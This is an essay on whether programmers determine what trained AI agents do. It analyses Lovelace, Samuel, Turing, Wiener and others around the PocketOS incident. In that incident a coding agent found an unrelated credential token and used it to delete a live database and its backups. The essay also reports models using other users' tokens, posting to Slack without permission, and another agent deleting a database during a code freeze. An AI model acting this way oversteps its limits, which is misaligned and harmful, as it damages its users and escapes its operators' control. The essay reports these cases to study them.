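# Do programmers set what a learning agent does when it combines its skills in unexpected ways?

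## What it can mean to say that a programmer set a machine's behaviour

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in a series of steps, such as editing files, running commands or calling web services, without a person directing each one. Most agents of 2026 run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. The model learns many abilities in training, and the agent sometimes combines them in a way that nobody ordered or expected. People have disagreed about how far designers set what a machine does since at least 1843, when Ada Lovelace remarked that a computing engine could do only what we know how to order it to perform. Here, "designer" means anyone who shapes an agent before it acts, whether by writing its code, choosing its training data and rewards, or giving it tools.

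In one case from April 2026, PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car rental companies, was using a coding agent called Cursor for a routine job in its staging environment, a test copy of a system that engineers keep apart from the live one. Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the firm's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, searched for other means of access, and found a token (a string of characters that works as a key to an online service) in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the firm's data, which deleted the storage volume holding the live database and the backups in the same volume. The deletion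 took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April.

Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that the resulting outage lasted more than 30 hours. Rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Railway had separate disaster backups, and its chief executive says in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane.

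Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the model produced a text stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and listing the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence, because the model generated the text after the event, in answer to a pointed question, and it may not match whatever in the network led to the command. Better evidence comes from Railway's own engineer, Abdelwahab, who confirms the command and the stray token in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Crane and Railway agree on these points even though they had good reason to blame each other. Crane complains, however, that every Railway token carries full powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds but concedes that the steps for creating a token did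 not make the right choice obvious.

### Written programs and trained networks

Unlike the agent that sent the command, Railway's interface is a written program, in which people chose each rule. It checked the token, then ran the requested operation, as it would have done for an ordinary deployment script. People can find the lines of code that made the deletion immediate, and Railway rewrote them within days, so that a deletion now waits 48 hours and a user can undo it. Written rules can still surprise their owners. Crane quotes the first reaction of Railway's chief executive, that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but the company's own code had made it possible, because an older entry point lacked the delay that the company had built into its dashboard.

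No comparable line of code leads from a failed login to a deletion inside the language model. A neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how an input turns into an output. For a language model the input is some text, and the output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. People choose the layout of the network, the data, a measure of success and a procedure for updating the weights. The weights themselves come out of running that procedure. In its simplest form each update is

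θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L is the loss (a number that is high when the outputs are poor), ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. The designers pick L, η and the data, and then a computer repeats the step an enormous number of times. Nobody picks θ. OpenAI, in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), puts it this way: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a survey of research into the inner workings of networks, draws the same line between capabilities, which networks learn, and the training process, which developers design.

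An agent such as Cursor contains both sorts of machinery. An ordinary program passes text to the model, picks out the commands in its replies and runs them. The designers also write a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The prompt is an input that makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't block any, even though it reads like a written rule. According to Crane, both Cursor's standard instructions and his own firm's project rules warned against destructive commands. He concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and he is right on that technical point.

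### How a language model comes by its abilities

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next fragment of a text from the preceding ones. The loss for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. With natural logarithms, p = 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and p = 0.01 a loss of about 4.6, so training corrects the network most strongly where it was most wrong. Designers shape this stage mainly by choosing the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, lists public web pages up to May 2025, private data from third parties, material from paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to this use, and text generated by the company. Software removed duplicates and filtered the rest. The designers chose the sources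 and filters, but there was far too much text for them to choose it sentence by sentence.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is a language model that has been trained on text but not yet trained further for tasks or conduct. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on how such a page would probably go on. Base models can already write code, translate and imitate many kinds of author, but they don't do so reliably on request. It is disputed how much of an agent's later behaviour is already present in the base model.

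Further training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, and reinforcement learning (RL) now makes up much of it. In RL, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure raises the probability of the steps in the attempts that received high rewards. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes an agent that selects actions and an environment that responds to them and produces numerical rewards. For a programming task, the reward might be 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A reward of this kind specifies what counts as success but not how to achieve it. Rewards can also come from human judgements of the model's answers, or from another model's. Anthropic used both for Claude Opus 4.6, with the stated intention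 of making it "helpful, honest, and harmless".

### Skills and compositions

A skill is a reusable ability that a system acquires in training, such as inserting an item in a list or calling a web service. A composition uses two or more skills together, so that the output of one feeds into or constrains another. An agent that sorts a list and then translates an unrelated letter has not composed its skills, because the sorting has no effect on the translation.

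The PocketOS deletion was a composition in this sense. An error message led the agent to search through files, where it found a string that the model recognised as a token. The agent then sent a web request with the token in the header and a volume's identifier in the body. Junior programmers routinely do each of these things. If the last step had been, say, registering a web domain, the agent would have been using the token for the purpose PocketOS made it for. According to Anthropic, customers who tried early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 reported "surprising and sometimes unwanted levels of thoroughness and resourcefulness". The trait that makes an agent useful when a login fails is hard to separate from the one that did the damage here. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a similar accident in which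 another agent running on Claude had been given a harmless task.

### Five senses of "set"

"The programmers set what it did" can mean at least five things, and people who argue over the sentence often have different ones in mind.

A designer *causes* an action if it would not have happened without something the designer did. In this weak sense, designers are among the causes of everything an agent does, much as parents are among the causes of everything their children do. A designer *specifies* an action by deciding it in advance, either directly or through a rule that produces it in the right circumstances. Someone who writes a payroll program specifies every deduction, including those for employees the firm has not yet hired. Much of the appeal of agents is that people don't have to specify every action. Chan and colleagues use "underspecification" for the degree to which a system can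 reach a goal set by its operators or designers without being told how.

A designer *intends* an action if they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. They *foresee* it if they expect it, even without intending it, as a dentist expects a procedure to hurt. Foresight can be more or less specific. For example, someone can be sure that some new driver will crash this year without knowing which one. A designer *controls* an action if they can prevent it, stop it while it is under way, or change how the system acts next time. They can have this power over an action they never specified, and they may fail to use it.

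In the PocketOS case, several parties count as designers. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor's makers wrote the program around it, and PocketOS supplied project rules and left a token where the agent could access it. Railway's choices determined what the agent's command could do, so Railway is also relevant, although it did not shape the agent.

| Sense | Did people set the deletion in this sense? | Grounds |
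|---|---|---|
| Cause | Yes | Without the training, the command-line access, the stray token and the undelayed delete, it would not have happened |
| Specify | No | Railway's code specified what the command does; nobody specified that the agent should send it, and written instructions warned against such commands |
| Intend | No | Anthropic aimed at a harmless assistant, and PocketOS wanted a routine job done |
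| Foresee | The kind of act, largely; this act, no | Similar acts were on record, but no one is known to have expected this one |
| Control | Before and after, yes; during, hardly | A narrower token or a delay would have prevented the loss; nine seconds left no time to step in |

The evidence for the foresight entry is mixed. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two months before the deletion, and it describes some very similar incidents. An employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where it had no login. It searched an internal system, found a token that belonged to a different user, and used that. On another occasion it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted to a public channel from its user's account. So Anthropic knew that the model sometimes used credentials it had not been given.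 But in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, graded by another model, it was more consistently cautious than its predecessor about risky operations, which Anthropic says include wiping data volumes. Yet when it worked through a graphical interface on tasks that were impossible as set, it resorted to unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models, even under instructions that discouraged them.

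News reports had also made the general danger familiar. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, described a Replit agent that reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, described a similar loss by an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, five weeks before PocketOS had its own. But no one person seems to have had all the relevant information. Anthropic knew how the model tended to handle tokens. Railway knew, or could have looked up, what its tokens allowed. PocketOS had put this token in the file and, Crane writes, had no idea that it could delete a volume.

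Control is just as unevenly spread, and it does not require specifying the behaviour. Railway gained a good deal of control by changing a few written rules. Anthropic has to change its models less directly, through training, and the effects can go further than it expects. In one experiment described on the company's Alignment Science blog, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misconduct then fell to zero in a test where it faced a dilemma itself and acted through tools. This surprised the researchers because the chats involved no tools. They had changed the model's conduct in the direction they wanted without specifying the new conduct or fully foreseeing how far the change would extend.

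### Two kinds of autonomy

Crane writes that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", and the word "autonomous" appears in most accounts of such cases. The word has two meanings that are easily confused. Operational autonomy is acting without step-by-step human direction, towards a goal that others may have set. Goal autonomy is deciding or revising one's own final goals. Philosophers often reserve the plain word "autonomy" for this second meaning, though their theories of it differ.

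Engineers mostly use "autonomy" in the operational sense. Chan and colleagues cite the roboticist George Bekey's definition, the ability to run for a long time without a human operator, and note that many factory robots meet it while doing only a narrow job. They also quote a stricter usage from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it has perceived and learned. Neither definition requires a system to have chosen its own ends. The PocketOS agent had operational autonomy while it searched for a token and sent the command. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe the deletion as an attempt to fix a problem, and the published accounts contain no sign that the agent had dropped its assigned job for some purpose of its own.

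## The view that designers set whatever a trained agent does

Some people conclude that if an agent pursues only goals that people gave it, whatever it does along the way is those people's work too. They grant that a coding agent can run for hours unattended and astonish everyone who built it, but they expect this of any complicated machine. They think that calling the result the agent's own hides the part people played in it. The view is older than electronic computers, and its defenders have had to restate it as machines changed.

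### What Lovelace meant by an order

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a commentary on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. The engine was to take its instructions from punched cards. In Note G of the commentary, Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

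Lovelace still believed that a machine could produce a result its makers don't already know. In Note F she explained that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had worked out before, so long as we know "the series of operations to be gone through". Her example was the motion of the moon, for which astronomers had published values for about 295 coefficients. The published values disagreed even in sign for fourteen coefficients and matched exactly for only 101 of the rest. She expected the engine to eliminate such errors of calculation. She also imagined people inventing laws for series at will and having the engine deduce numbers that they would not otherwise have thought of seeking, though she considered this little more than an amusement.

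An order in Lovelace's sense therefore specifies the steps, though the person giving it may not foresee the outcome. Her words "know how" still imply that somebody must be able to state the operations. In the PocketOS case, people knew how to order the model's training, but nobody could have written out the operations by which its weights turned a failed login into a request to delete a volume. Lovelace's remark covers the deletion only if ordering the training counts as ordering what the trained model does, a question she had no reason to consider.

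The British mathematician and physicist Douglas Hartree took up her point in 1949. Newspapers had begun to call calculating machines and autopilots "electronic brains", and Hartree objected that the phrase would make lay readers suppose such equipment could think for itself. He insisted, in a passage reproduced on Quotewise, that "all the thinking has to be done beforehand", partly by the designer and partly by the operator who writes the instructions for a particular problem. He applied this even to tasks that seem to involve judgement. But he was describing existing machines and left learning machines out of his claim. In lines that Turing quotes in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he went on to allow that someone might build equipment with a kind of conditioned reflex as a basis for learning, and he called the possibility "stimulating and exciting".

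### Samuel and the program that beat him

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, extended the claim to learning machines after building one. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn in eight to ten hours of play to beat the person who had written its program. Burck reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) that it was by then beating Samuel consistently.

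The program looked several moves ahead, gave each resulting position a score, and assumed that its opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. In the version that learned general lessons from its games, the score had roughly this form:

score = a·P + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆

P is the advantage in pieces, and each t measures some other feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move. The numbers in front are coefficients that set how much each feature counts. Samuel wrote the rules of checkers and the method of looking ahead, fixed the treatment of P, and supplied a list of 38 other features. The program selected 16 of them at a time and found the sign and size of each coefficient by comparing the score it had given a position with the score it obtained a move later by looking ahead. Features that had counted in the position's favour tended to gain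 weight if the later score was higher and lose weight if it was lower. The program periodically replaced the least informative feature with one held in reserve.

Samuel did not know the right coefficients, and he reports that this version of the program "never learned to play in a conventional manner", with weak openings but a good middle game. He had nevertheless fixed what it was learning to do. He notes that with the sign of P reversed, it would have become better and better at "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Without a fixed P, it might have met its own standard of consistency by scoring something irrelevant, such as the number of squares on the board.

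The feature list also shows how far Samuel had set the program's combinations. Of the 38 features, 27 were simple. He made the others by joining two simple features with a logical connective, so that a combination might count only when one feature was favourable and the other was not. Joining every pair in all four ways would have produced 1,404 combinations, too many to include, so he admitted a few at a time. The program could learn that a combination was valuable, but it could choose only from those Samuel had defined. He wanted it to generate its own features but wrote that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do that.

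Samuel drew on this experience when he replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in the same journal that learning machines may develop strategies that baffle their programmers. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

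Much depends on the word "subsidiary". Suppose the checkers program comes to favour positions that leave its pieces free to move. Samuel put in a rule that derives this preference from the goal of gaining pieces, but he did not put in the preference itself at that strength. His description of his own program is accurate if "put in" covers everything that such rules can yield. He told Burck that the machine beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and that it used no technique a person couldn't know.

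Samuel's view is harder to defend for language models, because what he knew about his own program is a poor guide to them. In his 1959 paper, he distinguished two ways of making machines learn. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he expected to lead to general-purpose learning machines. The other was to build a highly organised system to learn only certain specific things. He chose the second because it was practical at the time. The models inside present-day agents are much closer to the randomly connected network, and nobody has listed the features or combinations that they may use.

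He acknowledged one possible exception. Burck reports that he thought people might conceivably build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them, but that this was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Language models don't refute him here, because they aren't copies of a brain. Commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) noted how much more complex machines had become but still endorsed that paper's conclusion that their danger lay in human shortcomings and not in any independent will.

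### Later defenders

In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, defends Lovelace against enthusiasts for machine learning. He writes that a robot acts as it does because its program caused it to, "whether or not the programmer intended it". He grants that a designer may put so many layers of processing between detection and action that nobody can foresee what the system will do. But he argues that an observer who then thinks the system is deciding makes the same mistake as someone who sees continuous motion in a series of still photographs.

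Halpern also writes that robots will do "exactly what we have told them to do", a much stronger claim than the one about causes. His own example counts against it. He describes a program that learns to pick out pictures of cats and suggests that it may be relying on a single pixel that happened to be lit in every cat picture it received. Nobody told it to look at that pixel. Its makers did tell it to find whatever separates the two sets of pictures, which the pixel did, but in that sense "told" means that they set the test and accepted whatever passed it.

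Schlienger (2025), in *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI*, reaches a similar position from the philosophy of language. He argues that supposedly autonomous machines are extensions of human cognition because they run on written code, and that calling them autonomous hides the people who use them. His argument fits the ordinary program around a language model better than it fits the model's weights. Nobody wrote the weights, and they make one model behave differently from another of the same design.

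### Popa's argument from goals

The philosopher Elena Popa defends this view without relying on how much of the machine people wrote. Her paper *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) begins with a distinction from research on artificial life between constitutive autonomy, which concerns how a system operates and maintains itself, as a living body does, and behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system functions in relation to its environment and its programming. Only behavioural autonomy bears on her question, and she finds a weaker and a stronger sense of it in the literature. In the weaker sense, a machine runs without human intervention, which even a chatbot with a fixed stock of replies can do. In the stronger sense, it acts to achieve goals under varying conditions and may even set some goals.

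Popa's running example of the stronger sense is an app that monitors a user's mental health and learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it. She adopts a minimal definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings, does something by itself in them, and does so according to a goal or norm. An animal meets the last condition because survival and reproduction supply its goals, even if it cannot represent them. The app has no such biological goals. Its goal, that people in distress should seek help, comes from those who designed and approved it, and any further goals it sets itself are sub-goals that serve this one. Popa calls human goals constitutive because they are part of what makes the app an agent at all.

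Popa is willing to say that a learning system like the app acts, and she does not reduce it to a tool. A hammer's shape shows how it does its job, but the chain of causes in a learning system is longer and partly unintelligible.

She then takes up learned behaviour that nobody programmed. A Mars rover that has taught itself better ways to explore falls into a hole. A toy robot learns to run around the flat and injures a child. The health app infers too early that a user has recovered, stops recommending help, and the user falls ill again. Popa adapts the rover and the toy from Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who used such examples to argue that nobody is responsible for what learning machines do. She measures each outcome against what people wanted from the machine. The rover's fall defeats the purpose of exploring, so a later design needs better sensors or a companion machine to help it.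 The toy entertained the child but broke a safety norm that its makers also had to respect. The app failed at monitoring, which was its purpose. She accepts that designers may not anticipate such events the first time, and she agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control.

Popa's verdicts on the three cases are sensible, and they explain why we call the fall a malfunction and not just a movement. But a goal can supply the standard for judging an action without determining which action the agent takes. The goal of exploring Mars is compatible with many routes that avoid the hole. The rover took the route into the hole because of what it had learned and the ground in front of it. Similarly, in the PocketOS case, clearing the credential error was a sub-goal of a job the firm had assigned, and the deletion defeated that job. Popa's account identifies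 whose purpose the agent was serving and failed to serve, but it doesn't follow that anyone set the command the agent sent.

She also assumes that a machine ends up pursuing the goal its designers had in mind. Samuel's worry about a program that scores the number of squares shows how a learner can satisfy its built-in measure without achieving what its designers intended.

### The argument from design choices

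These writers provide most of what a modern defender of this view needs, but none of them makes the argument about an agent that combines skills. The strongest version of that argument would go as follows.

1. Designers choose an agent's architecture, training data, rewards, tools and working environment.
2. Whatever combination of skills the agent then produces follows from those choices and from the input it receives.
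3. An unforeseen consequence of what someone set up is still that person's doing.
4. Therefore any combination of skills that the agent produces, however unexpected, is its designers' doing.

The second premise can be put more exactly. Let A be the architecture, D the data, R the rewards, T the tools and environment, and x the input, with s and s′ for the random numbers that a computer uses in training and in choosing among likely outputs. Then

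weights = Train(A, D, R, s)

action = Act(weights, T, x, s′)

If everything on the right stays the same, so does the action. Neither line has a separate term for a contribution by the agent. Anything credited to the agent must therefore be among these quantities, and a defender of the view will say that people chose them.

The comparison with mathematics makes the conclusion more attractive. A theorem may follow from axioms whose author never thought of it. Turing remarked that philosophers too easily assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with it. Once we drop that assumption, surprise seems to prove very little, because a theorem can startle a later reader even though it was fixed when the author chose the axioms.

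An early result in AI shows where the comparison fails. In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote a program that found proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. Burck reports that in at least one case the program's proof was shorter and more elegant than theirs. That proof followed from Russell and Whitehead's axioms, but they did not find it, and nobody credits them with it. One might credit Newell, Simon and Shaw for writing the search method, but that is a different achievement from choosing axioms. So a result can follow from what a person laid down without being that person's work in any sense that earns credit.

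Another difference is that Russell and Whitehead wrote their axioms one by one and understood each of them, while the designers of a trained agent did not write or understand its weights this way. The designers are more like people who chose a procedure for generating axioms and published whatever it produced.

The first two premises establish only that designers help cause what an agent does. The input x also contributes, and it may be a web page by a stranger or an error message from another company's server. So do the values of s and s′, which no one chose. The premises do not show that designers specified or intended the combination, or that they could foresee it. A passage in Creative Computing (1977) attributes any thinking, learning or creating by a computer to its program, but rejects the idea that the programmer can accurately predict the computer's behaviour.

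The third premise moves from causing something to doing it, and that step holds only in some cases. If a man dams a stream and the water runs through an unknown crack into his neighbour's cellar, the flood is his doing, even though he did not foresee it. If he lends the neighbour a ladder and the neighbour uses it to burgle a house, the burglary is the neighbour's doing, because the neighbour decided on it. Yet the loan was as necessary to the burglary as the dam was to the flood. The premise therefore applies to an AI agent only if the agent is more like the water than the neighbour. The two sides disagree about this, so the premise cannot settle their dispute.

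### Are a pupil's acts the teacher's?

The same difficulty appears when the argument is applied to a school. A teacher chooses the lessons, the exercises, the marks and the classroom. Years later, a pupil combines chemistry from one course with bookkeeping from another and starts a business the teacher never imagined. The combination follows from the teaching, together with the pupil's nature and circumstances. If people are the authors of everything that follows from what they set up, even when they didn't foresee it, then the teacher founded the business. Hardly anyone would accept that, and people would be even less willing to convict the teacher if the business made explosives.

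Samuel would have answered that people have wills and machines do not. In the 1960 reply he wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Newell and Simon accepted something close to the second view. According to Burck, they argued that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program a person at birth and experience shapes them afterwards. Samuel has a problem even if Newell and Simon were wrong. If a pupil's acts are not the teacher's because the pupil has a will, then the argument from design choices needs a separate proof that no trained agent has whatever a will consists in, and a list of what designers chose doesn't provide that proof.

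A better reply, which doesn't depend on the will, is that a machine's designers choose much more than a teacher does. The teacher meets a child who already has a temperament, a family and wants of its own, sees that child for a few hours a week, and competes for influence with friends, books and other teachers. A model's developers set its size, training text and rewards, and decide when training stops. They can go back to an earlier copy and train it differently, run thousands of copies through the same situation before any customer uses one, or decide not to release the model. Popa's point about goals strengthens this reply, because a pupil's aims never come entirely from the school, whereas on her account an AI system has only the final aims that people gave it.

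This reply succeeds against the simple version of the objection. Designers have far more influence over a model than any teacher has over a pupil, and more power to test it, correct it or withhold it. For a system like Samuel's, the reply nearly vindicates the whole view, because he had written every feature the program could consider, including the combined ones, and could print the coefficients to see which it was using.

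The designers of a language model make broader choices, but they know less about what each one contains. A teacher who sets a single exercise has usually read it, whereas a model's developers have not read most of its training text, and the people who wrote that text were not designing an agent. Developers can choose all of a model's training without choosing each thing it will learn, let alone each way it may later combine two of those things. The choices are also divided, as in the PocketOS case, among parties who may know little of one another's work.

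The view that designers set whatever a trained agent does would be no stronger if a single designer had made all the choices. Suppose a tutor controlled every book, conversation and reward in a child's life from birth. We would hold the tutor responsible for a great deal, and might well say the child never had a fair chance to become its own person. But if the child grew up and opened a lock with a trick from a book on watchmaking, someone would still have to tell the tutor how it was done.

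## The view that learning takes behaviour out of designers' hands

People on the other side of this dispute think that learning itself reduces designers' control. They accept that designers choose the data, the rewards and the tools, but say that a machine that changes with experience will come to do things its designers neither ordered nor expected, and sometimes cannot stop. Alan Turing (1950), Norbert Wiener (1960) and Andreas Matthias (2004) each defended some version of this view. Their claims differ in ways that matter for an agent that combines its skills.

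### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing (1950) agreed with Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave no sign that a machine could learn. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other machine that works in discrete steps. If any such machine can learn, the right program would have made the Analytical Engine learn too. Lovelace's remark therefore describes the programs she knew about and does not establish a limit on machines in general.

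Turing then took up a version of Lovelace's objection on which a machine can never surprise us. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, because he does too little calculation to know what to expect, or does it hurriedly and takes risks. For example, he assumes that the voltage at one point must equal the voltage at another, forgets that he assumed it, and is surprised by the result of the experiment. This reply concerns only whether a designer *foresees* what a machine does. Even on that question it is weak, because Turing could have worked out the answer in advance by calculating more carefully.

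Later in the paper, while discussing whether laws of nature govern human behaviour, Turing gives an example where foresight is harder. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. Turing could work out the answer because he had the program. A trained network's designers, like anyone else who studies it through its answers, are closer to the position of the people he challenged, because the weights tell them far less than a written program would. Their task is easier than that challenge, though, because training pushes a network towards patterns, while Turing's program evidently had none that an outsider could use.

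In Turing's proposal for a "child machine", people specify the learner and choose its lessons, but nobody writes out the adult program that results. Turing estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, provided they never threw any work away. He wanted a quicker method, in which programmers would write a simple program that could learn and then educate it. He compared this program to a notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The programmers would see how well one design learned and then try another.

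One might object that a learning machine still follows rules that somebody wrote. Turing agreed that some of its rules never change, and said that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. He suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution, presumably because it stays in force while legislatures pass and repeal ordinary laws under it. Its drafters decided how laws would be made and left the laws themselves to those legislatures.

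Turing also saw that a teacher can specify very little through reward and punishment alone. Without some other channel, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. If each one answers a yes-or-no question, twenty of them can single out one possibility among 2²⁰, or about a million. That is far too few to specify a 100-character line of code, which is one possibility among 2⁶⁰⁰ if there are 64 characters to choose from. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take orders in a language as well. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he expected that very many forms of behaviour would do so. Likewise, many combinations of skills could earn a coding agent its reward for passing tests.

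Turing came close to the subject of combining skills when he discussed logical reasoning. At each step of an argument, a reasoner may apply any of a large number of rules, and the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. He thought a teacher might supply some of the maxims that guide this choice, and the machine might arrive at others from experience. A designer could then specify every rule of inference without specifying the order in which the machine uses them.

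Turing's remaining reply is that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". People who run ordinary calculations try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, and he thought Lovelace's remark looked strange once nobody had such a picture. His reply counts against the idea that the teacher specifies the machine's behaviour in Lovelace's sense, since you cannot order operations that you don't know about. The teacher's ignorance also makes *control* harder, because a teacher who cannot find the source of a bad habit will have trouble removing the habit without disturbing other things. But Turing adds that the teacher may still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent without knowing the mechanism.

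These replies are consistent with designers *causing* what the machine does and *intending* some of it. Turing's experimenter picks the designs and judges the pupils. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can change the next machine to remove it.

### Wiener on machines that outrun their makers

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the article that provoked Samuel's reply, rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people put it in. Wiener was especially worried that people took this belief to mean they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He argued that machines really do "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them dangerous as well as effective.

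Wiener's evidence was the checkers program. He granted that it could use only a rigid list of factors, but he found originality in its tactics and in the weights it gave those factors. He concluded that it was no longer under the "completely effective control" of its maker, Samuel. This is true only in the sense that Samuel's control was incomplete. Losing games to the program did not end his control, because he could still read its coefficients, change its goal or switch it off.

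Wiener's argument about time is much better. He allowed that we may always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but if we understand it only after the machine has finished, we cannot prevent any harm. He compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, people may have a switch that would stop a machine but not know that they should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

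This argument concerns control during the action, and the nine-second deletion at PocketOS fits it well. But the bottle factory need not learn anything, and six months is not fast. The problem there is that its owner gets the news too late. On Wiener's account, learning adds to this delay because designers lose their understanding of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and so take longer to see what it is doing. Since the problem is a mismatch between two speeds, people can also reduce it by slowing down the dangerous step. Railway's new delay on deletions does this whether or not anybody understands the model.

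Wiener said that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He worried that a machine that had learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. Such a machine would be pursuing the purpose people gave it, which they had stated badly, rather than aims it had acquired on its own. To that extent, Wiener's view was closer to Samuel's than their quarrel suggests.

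### Trivial and non-trivial surprises

The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix argues in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021) that Turing's reply about surprise missed Lovelace's point. Lovelace wrote about originating something and never mentioned surprise, and either can occur without the other. A rainbow may surprise us though it originates nothing, and a friend's original theorem may be just what we expected of her.

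Delacroix calls a surprise trivial if it comes merely from our limited ability to store and process information, and non-trivial if it leads us to revise our understanding of ourselves or of some part of the world. She also asks whether a surprise is "co-produced", that is, whether somebody's effort to originate something helped cause it. Turing's mistake about the voltages was trivial because we expect failures of calculation, as Delacroix (2017) had already argued in *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*.

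Delacroix has a similar complaint about a 1951 radio broadcast by Turing. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing said, "I should be inclined to say that the machine had originated something." Delacroix replies that nobody calls a toddler original just because an attentive mother cannot anticipate everything the toddler does.

One of Delacroix's examples of a non-trivial surprise is "move 37", played in 2016 by AlphaGo, a program that had learned to play the board game Go. The move was legal, but no expert had anticipated its value, and it forced experts to rethink widely shared strategic assumptions. Delacroix nevertheless denies that AlphaGo originated anything. She thinks the experts did, because they saw which assumptions the move called into question. To originate something, AlphaGo would have needed what she calls creative autonomy, the ability to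 question and change rules or conventions. It would also have needed to grasp other people's expectations well enough to challenge those expectations in a way people could follow.

This seems to give the experts too much credit. They had a move to interpret only because AlphaGo had used what it had learned to pick it from a vast number of others. We can credit AlphaGo with finding the move and still agree that it had no wish to change how people play Go. Delacroix's remark that machines lack the skill of interpretation is also out of date, since language models can now explain what readers of a genre expect and how a given text departs from it. Whether a machine ever *tries* to originate something is a separate question, and depends on whether it has aims of its own.

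Her distinction is more useful for judging what designers could have foreseen. Crane's surprise at what the token could do was mostly trivial in her sense, because he could have found out. Suppose a company gives an agent two tools, one that reads customers' calendars and one that books deliveries, after checking that neither reveals anything private. The agent learns to avoid days when customers are away. The delivery schedule is public, and burglars work out from its gaps which houses are empty. The company's engineers now have to give up their belief that tools that are safe separately are also safe together. More checks of the same kind would not have helped, because they were checking the tools one at a time.

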